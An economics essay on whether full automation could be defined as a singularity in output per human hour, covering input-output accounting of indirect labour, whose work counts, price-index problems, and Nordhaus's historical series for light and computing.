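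Output per hour, q, is an average over all the hours people work. It can rise while the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour, stays constant. Suppose automatic machines make 100 goods and each hour of handwork adds one more, so that total output is Y = 100 + H, where H is the hours worked. With 10 hours of work q is 11, with 1 hour it is 101, and with a tenth of an hour it is 1,001. The marginal product is one good an hour in all three cases.

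If the remaining employees watch the machines but contribute nothing, the marginal product is zero and q still diverges. The marginal product can also rise. In the economy with an elasticity of 2, at 0.01 hours of labour, a little extra labour adds goods at a rate of about 25 per hour, while the average is 2,550 per hour. q can diverge in all these cases.

This explains a disagreement in the comments on *Can growth continue*, where one reader thought that advanced AI would make labour productivity infinite and another that it would make it zero. They can both be right if the first means the average product of labour and the second means the marginal product. An essay by the investment firm Monk's Hill Ventures puts "Productivity → ∞" next to "Value of labor → $0" and calls the moment when the value of labour approaches zero the "Economic Singularity". But productivity can go to infinity without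 the value of labour going to zero, as in the handwork example, where an hour of labour produces as much as it ever did.

The wage is a third quantity. The labour share is the part of income that pays for human work, so it equals the hourly wage times H, divided by Y. Rearranging gives

wage = labour share × q

If output per hour is $50 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the hourly wage is $30. If output per hour then rises to $500, the wage stays at $30 with a labour share of 6 per cent, rises to $100 with a share of 20 per cent, and falls to $5 with a share of 1 per cent. How wages change as q diverges therefore depends on how fast the labour share falls.

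Economists disagree about how automation will affect wages. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, list predictions that wages will fall, rise more slowly than output, keep pace with it or rise faster. Mookherjee and Ray, in *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, argue that the labour share tends to zero because people can accumulate machines indefinitely but cannot clone themselves, and that real wages could still rise forever. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation can make wages collapse to the level of the return on capital, but workers gain again if automated research speeds up technical progress enough. In one of the paper's simulations, wages grow faster and faster towards a singularity in output, even as the labour share declines.

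A firm that faces no competition for workers, like the one in Barkan's model, can also pay them a wage below their marginal product. So q doesn't measure how well workers are doing, and at H = 0 there are no wages, however many goods there are.

### Turning the ratio upside down

An obvious objection is that the infinity comes from the choice of variable. One can instead record hours per good, which is 1/q. This is a natural measure, since a car manufacturer may well prefer to know that a car takes 20 hours of labour rather than that an hour of labour makes a twentieth of a car. On the straight-line path, hours per good fall from 1 in year 0 to 0.5 in year 5, 0.1 in year 9 and 0 in year 10, so they remain finite throughout.

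The objection becomes more serious when we consider the time saved. When q reaches 100, people have stopped doing 99 of the original 100 hours of work. Any further rise in q, even to infinity, can save only the one hour that is left. To someone who cares about freedom from work, the first halving of the hours matters far more than the hundredth.

One answer is that zero hours is a special point on either scale. It stays zero if labour is measured in minutes or goods in dozens, whereas the zero points of the Celsius scale and of intelligence test scores are arbitrary. Hours cannot be negative, so hours per good must stop falling at zero. An economy could also reach zero hours per good, but it could not reach an infinite population or produce an infinite quantity of goods.

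Another answer is to measure proportional change. On the straight-line path, hours per good are falling at a rate of 100 per cent a year in year 9 and 1,000 per cent a year at 9.9, and this rate diverges at year 10 exactly as the growth rate of q does. Economists have good reason to use proportions, because percentages do not depend on units. But proportions give the last hour far more weight than the first 99, and whether it deserves that weight is the point in dispute.

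Hours per good may also have a milder singularity. If they fall in a straight line to zero and stay there, their graph has a corner at year 10, where the slope jumps from −0.1 to 0. The corner disappears if the slope reaches zero gradually, for example if hours per good follow (1 − t/10)² until year 10. This curve still has a singularity under a stricter standard, which requires the function to be analytic. A function is analytic at a point if a power series (a sum of multiples of t, t², t³ and so on, usually endless) reproduces it near that point. An analytic function that is zero throughout an interval must be zero everywhere. So if people work before year 10 and never afterwards, hours per good cannot be analytic at year 10, however smoothly they reach zero.

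That justifies the word "singularity" only on a technicality, because the same argument applies to anything that runs out for good. When automatic exchanges replaced the operators who connected local telephone calls by hand, the operators' hours per call fell to zero and calls per operator hour diverged, but this was not a turning point in human history. Zero hours would matter for a whole economy because the hours include everybody's work, not because the ratio becomes infinite.

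According to TechTarget's *Singularity (the)*, matter at the centre of a black hole is compressed to zero volume and infinite density. Density is a ratio like q, and its inverse, the volume per kilogram, simply falls to zero. Physicists still speak of a singularity because general relativity cannot describe the path of falling matter beyond the centre. The theory of production, by contrast, still applies at H = 0. In the economy with an elasticity of 2, the formula that gives 100 goods for 100 hours gives 25 goods for zero hours.

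The breakdown is in the use of labour productivity to describe the economy. This fits Sandberg's reading of a singularity as the edge of the region where a theory applies, but it is much less than most people mean by the word. Monk's Hill Ventures uses a stricter definition, in which a key parameter goes to zero or infinity and makes the system unpredictable. Inverting the ratio would therefore make no difference, but the unpredictability would need a separate argument, since an economy that runs without labour could be quite monotonous.

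### Needing people and employing them

The published definition closest to this proposal is in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a study of economic growth and the risk of human extinction from AI. Growiec and Prettner describe the technological singularity as a state in which the world economy and civilisation can keep going without any contribution from people, a definition that does not require any quantity to become infinite. They expect this threshold to be reached when AI lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

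Growiec and Prettner consider infinite output in finite time physically impossible. They expect growth after the threshold to rise at most towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek apply the literal mathematical sense of "singularity" only to output that becomes infinite at a finite date, and otherwise mostly avoid the word because authors use it in so many ways. Defining the singularity by output per human hour would give the state that Growiec and Prettner describe a real mathematical divergence without requiring infinite output.

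The match is imperfect because Growiec and Prettner ask whether the economy needs people, whereas q depends on whether people work. Machines might be able to run everything while some people keep their jobs, perhaps because they are cheap to employ or because customers like dealing with a human. Growiec and Prettner note that people could still find work after the threshold for as long as they can compete with machines on price. The singularity as Growiec and Prettner define it would then have happened, but q would be finite. Even one person doing an hour of ceremonial work a year would keep q finite, if that hour counted as labour.

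If the signature were a real decision that the economy needed, there would be no singularity yet under either definition. Growiec and Prettner argue that continuing to rely on slow human decisions would severely limit growth and rule out the singularity, and they expect competition to push people out of decision-making. Neither definition distinguishes a good outcome from a terrible one. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios range from abundance that benefits everyone to human extinction, and human hours could be zero in both.

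The definitions can also differ the other way round. A factory that runs unattended overnight uses no labour during those hours, so its output per hour of labour is undefined every night. It still needs people in the morning to clear jams, deliver materials and make repairs. A whole economy could run without labour for longer, using machines and stocks that people had made earlier. We could conclude that people were no longer needed only if labour stayed at zero long enough for the machines to wear out and for other machines to replace them.

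## Counting all the human labour behind a good

Economists distinguish direct labour, the hours spent making a good itself, from indirect labour, the hours spent making the machines and materials it needs. Output per human hour has to include both. Otherwise, a single factory with no workers would have infinite output per hour and count as a singularity, even if people had built its machines, mined the metal for them and run the power station.

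Cotton spinning shows how far direct labour can fall. *Measuring total labour productivity in the open economy* (Brondino, Fora Alcalde and Casaú Guirao, 2024) cites estimates of the hours that operatives needed to process 100 pounds of cotton. Hand spinners in eighteenth-century India took more than 50,000 hours. In England, a spinning machine called Crompton's mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by 1795. These figures count only the operatives' hours, not those of the people who built the mules and supplied the power. Direct labour alone can therefore mislead, a warning that Garbellini and Wirkierman trace to the economist Wassily Leontief in 1953.

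### Adding up the hours

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev showed in 1898 that indirect labour can be counted using only the production methods in current use, as Kurz and Salvadori explain in their account of the origins of input-output analysis. Nobody has to trace how people made today's machines with older machines, and those with still older ones, back to stone tools. The total is the hours it takes today to make a good and to replace everything that making it uses up.

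Suppose that making a machine uses up 0.2 machines through wear and takes 1 hour of direct labour. If m is the total hours of labour per machine, then m = 1 + 0.2m, so m is 1.25. If making a good uses up 0.1 machines and takes half an hour of direct labour, its total labour is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.625 hours. That gives 1.6 goods per hour of labour, compared with 2 if only direct labour is counted.

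For any number of products, the equation is v = l + vA, and its solution is

v = l(I − A)^(−1)

- v is the list of total hours per unit of each product.
- l is the list of direct hours per unit, here 1 for the machine and 0.5 for the good.
- A is a table of inputs. Each column shows how much of every product it takes to make one unit of the product that the column stands for. Here the machine's column contains 0.2 machines and no goods, and the good's column contains 0.1 machines and no goods.
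- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and plays the part of the number 1.
- The exponent −1 stands for the inverse of a matrix, the counterpart of a reciprocal.

*Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explains that each column of the inverse lists everything that goes into one unit of a final product. The good's column contains 0.125 machines and one unit of the good itself. Each machine takes 1 hour of direct labour and each unit of the good takes 0.5, so the total is again 0.125 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.625 hours.

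The same total comes from the infinite sum l + lA + lA² + …, which for the good is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.004 and so on. Half an hour of labour goes into making the good itself, a tenth of an hour into the machines it uses up, a fiftieth into the machines used up in making those, and less into each earlier stage.

Brondino and colleagues call the reciprocal of total hours per good "total labour productivity". For a whole economy that keeps replacing its machines, this equals q. To make 800 goods a year, the economy in the example needs 100 new machines, 80 to replace those worn out making goods and 20 to replace those worn out making machines. Making the goods takes 400 hours and making the machines takes 100, so q is 800 goods divided by 500 hours, or 1.6. If the economy stopped replacing its machines, q would rise to 2 for a while, but v would stay the same because it includes the labour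 needed to replace what each good uses up.

### Automating one stage or all of them

| Stages automated | Direct hours per machine | Direct hours per good | Total hours per good | Goods per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| Final stage | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Machine-making | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Automating the final stage makes direct productivity infinite but raises total productivity only to 8 goods an hour. This figure assumes that the automatic factory wears out no more machines per good than the old one. If it wears out 0.5 machines per good instead of 0.1, each good takes 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 hours of labour, the same as before automation, because all the factory's labour has moved to the machine works.

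Even a little human labour early in the chain keeps q from diverging. If the only labour is a one-minute inspection of each new machine, each good still takes 7.5 seconds of labour, so q is 480 goods an hour.

For q to diverge, labour must therefore fall to zero at every stage. The machines must also make more machines than they use up. If making one machine used up 1.1 machines, a stock of 100 could produce only about 91 successors, and those only about 83, so production would eventually stop even though it took no labour. The proposal requires a set of machines that can reproduce itself and all its inputs without human labour, with enough left over to make goods.

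The mathematician and economist Georg von Charasoff described something similar in 1910. *Charasoff and Dmitriev* (Mori, 2010) explains that Charasoff's "basic production" reproduces its own means of production without outside help and also supports the production of luxuries. Charasoff counted the workers' food among those means, whereas fully automatic production would need only things like fuel and spare parts.

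His distinction also shows where leftover labour matters. If electricity takes any human work, so does everything made with electricity. Hand-carved violins may also take human work, but if nobody uses them to make anything else, they add no hours to the labour needed for bread. Total labour productivity in bread could then diverge while violin makers were still at work, although q for the whole economy would be finite.

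### If people vanished

Elias proposes a test that fits this condition well, which is to ask what would happen to technology if all humans disappeared. He expects that, at present, data centres would rust, factories would stop and Waymo's driverless cars would run low on charge without their human supervisors. He would replace the term "technological singularity" with the transition from "dead" technology, which depends on something else to produce it, to "living" technology, which produces itself.

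*Viewpoint* (2018), an essay on AI and labour, also recognises that the ability to reproduce is separate from intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to build a computer, and bacteria copy themselves without any intelligence.

Elias's test is stricter than requiring v to reach zero, because he asks whether technology would keep improving as well as functioning. Machines that made exact copies of themselves forever would need no labour but would not improve. His test also removes customers as well as workers. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes an economy with no human involvement in manufacturing or management, whose objective is to maximise production weighted by human market prices. Its total labour per good is zero. If people vanished, there would be no new market prices to guide production, and whether the machines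 carried on would depend on how their designers had provided for that case.

### Profit without labour

Dmitriev used the case of production without labour to examine where profit comes from. Marx had argued that it comes from surplus labour, the hours that workers put in beyond those needed to produce their own wages. Dmitriev usually assumed that tracing a good's inputs back through earlier stages would eventually lead to something made by labour alone. Under that assumption, he in effect proved that profit is positive only if there is surplus labour. But Mori reports that Dmitriev also considered an example without the assumption and found that profit could exist with no labour at all, which means the theorem does not hold in general.

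In the two-stage example, when both stages are automatic, an owner who uses up 0.2 machines gets one machine back, a profit of 400 per cent. For goods to earn the same rate, a good that uses up 0.1 machines must sell for half a machine. So a good can contain no human labour and still have a price. Profit here is a physical surplus, much as it was for the economist Robert Torrens. According to Kurz and Salvadori, Torrens calculated farming profit in 1820 by comparing the net output of corn with the corn needed for seed and for the workers' food.

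Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite, that almost wholly automated production must have a profit rate near zero. In Marx's theory, the profit rate is surplus value divided by the value of machines, materials and wages, all measured in labour. Production with hardly any wages can create very little surplus value, so the rate seems to fall to almost zero.

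This overlooks the indirect labour that goes into making machines. If that labour also keeps falling, the machines' value shrinks along with the surplus. Suppose workers in the example earn one good per hour. Before automation, the profit rate is 43 per cent. If direct labour falls to a hundredth of its old level in both stages, the rate rises to 388 per cent, and it approaches 400 per cent as labour goes to zero. At exactly zero, Marx's formula gives zero divided by zero, but the physical calculation still gives 400 per cent. Profits might fall for other reasons, such as a shortage of land or energy, but not simply because nobody works.

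Machines could also generate enough revenue to cover their own replacement long before they could be built and run without human labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes the point where automation finances itself from both its technical capacity and the continuing role of human labour. An automated factory whose profits cover the wages of the people who build its machines is financially self-sufficient, but q is still finite because those people's hours count.

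### A singularity in the matrix

The formula for v also fails when the matrix I − A has no inverse. Suppose methods of production are fixed and each machine takes one hour of direct labour. If making a machine uses up 0.2 machines, total labour per machine is 1.25 hours. At 0.9 machines it is 10 hours, and at 0.99 it is 100. As the number approaches 1, where the machine industry uses up everything it makes, labour per machine goes to infinity and output per hour goes to zero.

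The opposite can happen if producers are free to change their methods. *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025), which revises the paper on production networks discussed earlier, describes two industries that use labour and each other's products. When both become more productive, their products get cheaper relative to labour. Each industry then buys more from the other and uses less labour per unit of output, which makes its own product cheaper still.

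Let z1 and z2 be the productivity levels of the industries, σ the elasticity of substitution, and s a number that is larger the more the industries rely on each other's products. Everything depends on the quantity

D = 1 − s(z1z2)^(σ−1)

which is the determinant of the matrix in their model. A matrix has no inverse when its determinant is zero. In one of their examples, σ is 1.5 and s is 0.6. If the two industries are identical, their equations give these results:

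| Productivity of both industries | Total hours per good | Goods per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.376 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.098 | 10 |
| 1.6 | 0.005 | 199 |
| 1.66 | 0.00005 | about 21,000 |
| approaching 1⅔ | approaches 0 | diverges |

Output per hour diverges after productivity improves by only two-thirds, because the industries can then keep each other supplied without people. At the starting level of productivity, one unit of either product can yield 0.6 units of the other without labour, so an economy run on machines alone would shrink with each round of production. At 1⅔ times that level, one unit yields exactly one unit. The singular matrix is therefore another form of the self-reproduction condition, except that here firms give up labour gradually as other inputs become cheaper, instead of automating one stage at a time.

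Nakano and Nishimura's model keeps the size of the workforce fixed, so q diverges because output becomes infinite. This is a drawback for a definition that was meant to avoid infinite output. One can instead hold output constant and let the hours worked fall to zero, since the labour needed per good is the same in both cases. The model also cannot describe the economy after the singularity, because its equations then have no solution with positive prices.

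### Whose hours count

All these calculations assume an agreed definition of human labour. Suppose that production workers in some country stop working in year 10, and the foreign workers who make its imported machines stop in year 14. Supervisors work until year 20, and people cook and clean at home until year 35. The owners never stop working, but they spend only one hour a year deciding what the machines should make. The table adds these kinds of work one at a time.

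| Work included in H | When q diverges |
|---|---|
| Domestic production work | Year 10 |
| Also foreign production work | Year 14 |
| Also supervision | Year 20 |
| Also unpaid housework | Year 35 |
| Also owners' decisions | Never |

The date depends only on which included kind of work ends last, however few hours it takes.

Foreign labour matters because a country can raise its productivity by moving work abroad. If the country in the two-stage example imports all its machines, its own labour per good falls from 0.625 to 0.5 hours without any technical progress. If it then automates the final stage, its domestic productivity diverges, although foreigners using the same methods still put 0.125 hours into each good. Brondino and colleagues develop a correction, suggested by the economist Luigi Pasinetti, that adds the domestic labour used to produce the exports that pay for imports. This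 works as long as exports take labour. For example, if a machine costs two exported goods, the total returns to 0.625 hours. But once the final stage is automatic, the exports take no domestic labour either, and the corrected measure also diverges. Only a count of workers everywhere avoids this error, so H must be worldwide to define a singularity in human history.

A useful test of whether supervision or a decision counts as labour is whether one could pay someone else to do it. Watching a control panel counts, as does choosing investments, which fund managers do for a living, but deciding what one would like for dinner does not. The distinction matters for an economy like McAllester's, where market prices reflect consumers' choices. If those choices counted as labour, q could not diverge as long as people kept making them.

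By the same test, cooking and childcare at home are labour. Official productivity figures mostly leave out both the hours of unpaid housework and what it produces, such as meals. This is consistent, but it means that the official q would diverge when the last paid job ended, even if people still spent hours a day looking after their children. A definition that includes home-cooked meals in Y must also include the cook's time in H.

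AI systems also depend on past human work, since they learn from text and code that people wrote. Dmitriev's method does not count this work in the hours behind today's goods, because nobody has to repeat it for production to continue. The invention of the wheel is excluded for the same reason. If AI systems needed a steady supply of new human writing or feedback, those hours would count.

Human labour is hardest to count when a worker could be classed as either a person or a machine. One example is a brain emulation, a computer program that would reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. If emulations did all the work and counted as machines, q would diverge on the day the last biological worker stopped. If they counted as people, H might grow enormously as they copied themselves, and it would be unclear how to measure their hours. An emulation running a thousand times faster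 than a brain could experience a thousand hours of work in one hour by the clock. If it made 100 goods in that time, q would be 100 using clock hours but 0.1 using experienced hours.

People might also enhance themselves instead of building replacements, one of Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Someone with a brain implant who ran all the world's factories in one hour a year would still be doing an hour of human labour. The singularity would have happened by Vinge's definition, but q would be finite.

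## Adding up different goods

Measuring output per human hour also requires a single figure for output. If an economy makes one uniform good, that figure is a count. Real economies make bread, haircuts and software, so someone has to decide how many loaves equal one haircut, and that decision can change the result enormously.

Suppose an economy makes only light and care. Fifty hours of work produce 50 units of light, another fifty hours produce 50 units of care, and each unit sells for 1. Machines then take over light production and make 50,000 units with no human labour. Fifty hours of work still produce 50 units of care.

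| How output is added up | q before | q after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the old prices | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001-fold |
| At new prices, with light free | 0.5 | 1 | 2-fold |
| In baskets of one unit of each | 0.5 | 1 | 2-fold |

At the old prices, output rises from 100 to 50,050 while the hours halve. At the new prices only care has any value, so output is 50 before and after, and q doubles because the hours halve. The basket measure also doubles, because a basket used to take two hours and now takes one. The economy can fill only 50 baskets because it has 50 units of care, so the other 49,950 units of light add nothing to this measure.

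Economists call this the index-number problem. When prices and quantities change together, measured growth depends on whether the statistician uses the old prices or the new ones, and neither set is right for the whole change. The old prices wrongly imply that someone who already has 50 units of light would pay 1 for each of the next 49,950, and the new prices wrongly imply that they would give up the first 50 for nothing.

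Electronics are a real example. In *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, johnswentworth (2024) points out that people now carry devices that would have cost millions of dollars in 1984. At 1984 prices, gross domestic product (GDP) has therefore grown by several orders of magnitude, nearly all of it from electronics. At 2024 prices, the digital electronics made before about 2004 are worth almost nothing, so they add almost nothing to growth in those years.

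### Chained output

Until 1996, the official measure of US real GDP valued output at the prices of a single base year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles it, found that this overstated growth after the base year and understated it before. Output tends to grow fastest for the goods whose prices fall most, so old prices give those goods too much weight.

The bureau now uses chaining. It calculates growth from each period to the next at both periods' prices, takes the geometric mean of the two results, and multiplies these means together over time. If the whole change in the example happened in one step, chained output per hour would rise by a factor of √(1,001 × 2), or about 45.

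If the change happened gradually, the result would depend on what people spent along the way. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell explains that real growth is then the average of the goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If a good accounts for 20 per cent of spending, a 1 per cent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 per cent to the total.

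The table shows the same change in three economies that differ only in people's tastes. The elasticity is the percentage by which people increase their use of light, relative to care, when the relative price of light falls by 1 per cent. The final price of light is the price at which people buy all 50,000 units, with care still selling for 1.

| Elasticity | Final price of light | Light's share of spending | Rise in chained output per hour |
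|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 0.001 | 50% | 63-fold |
| 2 | 0.03 | 97% | 532-fold |

With an elasticity of 1, people always spend half their money on light. A thousandfold increase in light then counts as a √1,000-fold (about 32-fold) increase in output, and halving the hours doubles that to 63. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on light falls so quickly that even infinite light could not raise q more than fourfold while care stayed the same. The machines, goods and hours are identical in all three rows, so the size of the rise depends on people's tastes as much as on the technology.

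### Whether computation takes over

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), used the same elasticity to judge Kurzweil's forecast. If computers double in power every two years, they become about a thousand times more powerful in twenty. Quiggin saw two possible outcomes. Computers might do mostly what they already did, but very fast and almost for free, in which case their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital technology might take over more and more of production, and each industry it entered would start to grow as fast as computing. In his view, this had already happened in communications, where productivity growth rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

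The elasticity of demand for computation determines which of these happens. Suppose computation starts with 1 per cent of all spending and its relative price halves ten times. Its share rises to about 91 per cent if the elasticity is 2, but falls to 0.03 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps the share stable and lets the economy continue to grow at around 3 per cent a year, which is why Quiggin called this case a knife-edge.

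He also suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 because many problems may eventually resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponential growth in computation. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit above 1.

Quiggin (2026) reissued the argument on 29 November under the same title and applied it to AI, where the price of processing a token is falling steeply and demand is growing fast. If superintelligent agents become a reality, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, he expects a few fields such as coding and mathematics to change radically, others to change little, and most of the money invested in giant data centres to be lost. He currently finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says nobody can tell.

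The elasticity may not stay the same for long. Trammell cites historical evidence that as several important kinds of goods became more abundant, their shares of spending first rose, then fell as people had nearly as much as they wanted. The share spent on computation could also rise and then fall.

A high elasticity also doesn't bring the hours of labour to zero. In the example with an elasticity of 2, care still takes 50 hours even though 97 per cent of spending goes to light. The hours would fall further only if machines took over care too, as in Quiggin's scenario where digital technology spreads from industry to industry.

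### Light and computation per hour of work

Economists have measured something close to output per hour for single goods over very long periods. William Nordhaus did this for light in the 1990s. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood, burned an eggcup of sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recorded the brightness of each with a light meter. He could then compare the light itself instead of the price of candles, lamps or fuel. Combined with data on prices and wages, his measurements showed how much light people could get for their work.

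The BBC gives his results as how long a modern bulb would take to produce the light from 60 hours of work. The figure for tallow candles is converted from their brightness.

| Source of light | Light from 60 hours of work | Compared with a wood fire |
|---|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes | 1 |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours | 11 |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days | 270 |
| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | over 5 months | 4,000 |
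| Filament bulb, 1990 | 10 years | 97,000 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, about 1992 | 52 years | 500,000 |

The fivefold rise at the end comes almost entirely from a new kind of bulb, the compact fluorescent. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports that filament bulbs gave about 14 lumens per watt in 1990, while compact fluorescent bulbs gave 68 in 1992.

Nordhaus estimates in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* that conventional statistics understated the growth in the output of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

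His figures for computation are far larger. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compares 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with a person doing sums by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the computation an hour's wages could buy rose 73 trillion-fold, or about 20 per cent a year. Nearly all of this rise came after growth sped up sharply around 1944. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

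Nordhaus also estimates the computing power available per hour worked in the whole US economy. It was about 0.001 units in 1900, one unit by the middle of the century, and a trillion units by 2005. If computation were the only good, q would have risen a quadrillion-fold in a century.

People don't usually call either of these rises a singularity. Both are finite at every date, and people went on working. Their effect on the economy also depended on how much of it the goods made up. Computers, software and office equipment were only 0.1 per cent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. Nordhaus argues that this small share is why such rapid progress mattered little for the economy as a whole until late in the twentieth century. He adds that as computation got cheaper, the value of an additional unit probably fell just as fast.

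### Hours to make a good and hours to buy it

These figures mix the labour needed to produce a good, which the definition of q requires, with the time someone must work to earn its price. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026) presents Nordhaus's data on light as the labour needed to produce it, while Blinderman's interactive story (2020) describes the same data as the light that workers could buy. The two quantities are the same for a wood fire, since people gathered the wood themselves. For an electric bulb, the figure depends on the prices of the bulb and the electricity, divided by the wage.

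Nordhaus's series for computation is also a cost divided by a wage. He calls it the inverse of total labour productivity, but the cost includes interest and depreciation on the machines, as well as labour.

If everybody earns the same wage, the two quantities are related by

hours to buy = hours to make / labour's share of the price

where labour's share includes the wages paid at every earlier stage of production. Suppose a lamp costs $30 and the wage is $30 an hour, so that a lamp takes one hour to buy. If $15 of the price goes to workers along the whole supply chain, the lamp takes half an hour to make.

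The difference between hours to buy and hours to make hardly affects the history of light or computation. If labour's share of the price falls from all to half, hours to buy only double relative to hours to make, which is tiny next to a rise of 500,000-fold or 73 trillion-fold. But the difference matters a great deal as labour disappears. If machines do all the work and their owners still charge $15 for the lamp, it takes no hours to make and half an hour to buy. Free software takes no hours to buy but may have taken thousands to write. And once nobody earns a wage, hours to buy cannot be calculated, however many lamps there are. Series like Nordhaus's are therefore useful for describing the past but cannot be used to locate a singularity in q.

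### Better goods and new ones

Light has a natural unit, the lumen-hour, but most goods change in ways that no single unit measures. The BBC gives the example of travelling from Lisbon to Luanda, which took Portuguese explorers months, steamships days and aeroplanes hours. If travellers willingly pay twice as much to fly, it makes little sense to record that the journey has doubled in price.

Statisticians try to adjust for quality with hedonic price indices, which estimate a good's price from its measurable features. For a computer, these might include speed and memory. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compares the method to pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box.

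Even computation is a mix of different goods. The earliest machines in Nordhaus's study only added, whereas the tests for recent ones include image recognition and simulations in nuclear physics. Nordhaus had to link a series of different tests into one index, so he checked the result by having a modern computer do simple sums. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion times in the linked index, so the linking had caused no serious error for arithmetic. Modern tasks can't be checked this way because nobody could do them in 1850. Nordhaus thinks an index based on them would have risen even faster.

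AI services are even harder to add up with other goods. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a quality-adjusted price index for them, and acknowledges that errors in measuring capability carry over into the index. Those errors then affect measured output. The proposal uses goods because intelligence has no unit, but it still faces that problem when intelligence is one of the goods.

Entirely new goods can make measured growth fall even as people become better off. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1 per cent a year. Food becomes so plentiful that people spend a growing share of their money on music, so real growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent, even though people have music in addition to all the food they would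 have had without it.

If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls further. The economy then has the same goods it would have had if nobody had invented the quartets, but a lower real GDP. Chained output therefore depends on the path an economy has taken as well as on what it produces. Trammell explains that this cannot happen if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and the rich divide their spending between goods in the same proportions as the poor, as in the table of elasticities above, but real people don't meet these conditions.

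Another of his examples has a singularity in every good but none in the total. Productivity in good number n at time t is 1/(n − t), so good 5, for example, becomes free in year 5. The enjoyment anyone can get from a single good is limited. People start buying good 5 in year 4, spend the most on it about four months before it becomes free, and have moved their spending to later goods by year 5. Chained output grows at a constant 400 per cent a year, so if people work the same hours every year, q is finite at every date.

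*What do GDP growth curves really mean* draws a similar conclusion about AI. Real GDP would probably look smooth even after a huge technological jump, because the calculation would use prices from after the jump, which would give most weight to whatever AI had not transformed.

Going back to fixed prices would not solve the problem. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, output would increase enormously, but the world would only have gained a lot of free orange juice.

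### When no good needs labour

The choice of weights matters much less if machines take over the production of every good. Suppose that in the economy with light and care, machines gradually take over care as well, while output stays at 50,000 units of light and 50 of care.

| Hours of work | q at the original prices | q with light free |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 5 | 10,010 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
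| 0 | undefined | undefined |

The two measures always differ by a factor of 1,001, but both grow without limit as the hours approach zero. The same is true of any measure with fixed weights, as long as at least one good with a positive weight doesn't run out. Chained output per hour also grows without limit if no quantity falls, because an average of growth rates that are all zero or more cannot be negative. If quantities rise and fall, chained output can drift downwards even when they return to their old levels, so it is safer to require a floor under the physical quantities than under the index.

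If each good is weighted by the hours of labour it currently takes to make, q never diverges, because total output always equals total hours. So q stays at 1 until hours reach zero, when it becomes zero divided by zero. Nobody would use this weighting to measure growth, since it would show no progress when the same work produced twice as much. But the claim about "any reasonable weighting" still depends on ruling some weightings out.

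The list of goods matters more than their weights. Everything people bought in 1900 might one day take no labour to produce, while people still worked full time on things that nobody in 1900 had imagined. Output per hour would then diverge for that fixed basket of goods but not for the whole economy. A definition that uses the hours of all human labour has to include the new goods, and each one that needs human work postpones the singularity.

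Some goods need human work by definition. If concertgoers regard a performance by people as a different good from the same notes played by a machine, then even better machines can't supply it without human labour. As long as musicians play for them, H stays above zero, and q can't diverge while output is finite, whatever weights are chosen.

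## Whether human hours would ever reach zero

Live music is only one reason people might never stop working entirely. Machines may be unable to do some essential task, in which case output per human hour can hit a ceiling. People may also keep jobs that the economy could easily do without. Output per human hour can then grow forever without a singularity, even long after production has stopped depending on human work.

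### Tasks that hold back output

The earlier economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 has such a ceiling. With A for the amount of machine work, its production function can be written as

Y = 2/(1/A + 1/H)

The table keeps human work at 100 hours and increases machine work.

| A | Y | q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 200 | 133 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 199.98 | 1.9998 |
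| without limit | approaches 200 | approaches 2 |

As A grows, 1/A approaches zero and Y approaches 2H, so the ceiling on q is again 2. If people preferred free time to extra goods, they would still need 50 hours to make the original 100 goods, because their work is a bottleneck task, meaning that nothing can be produced without it.

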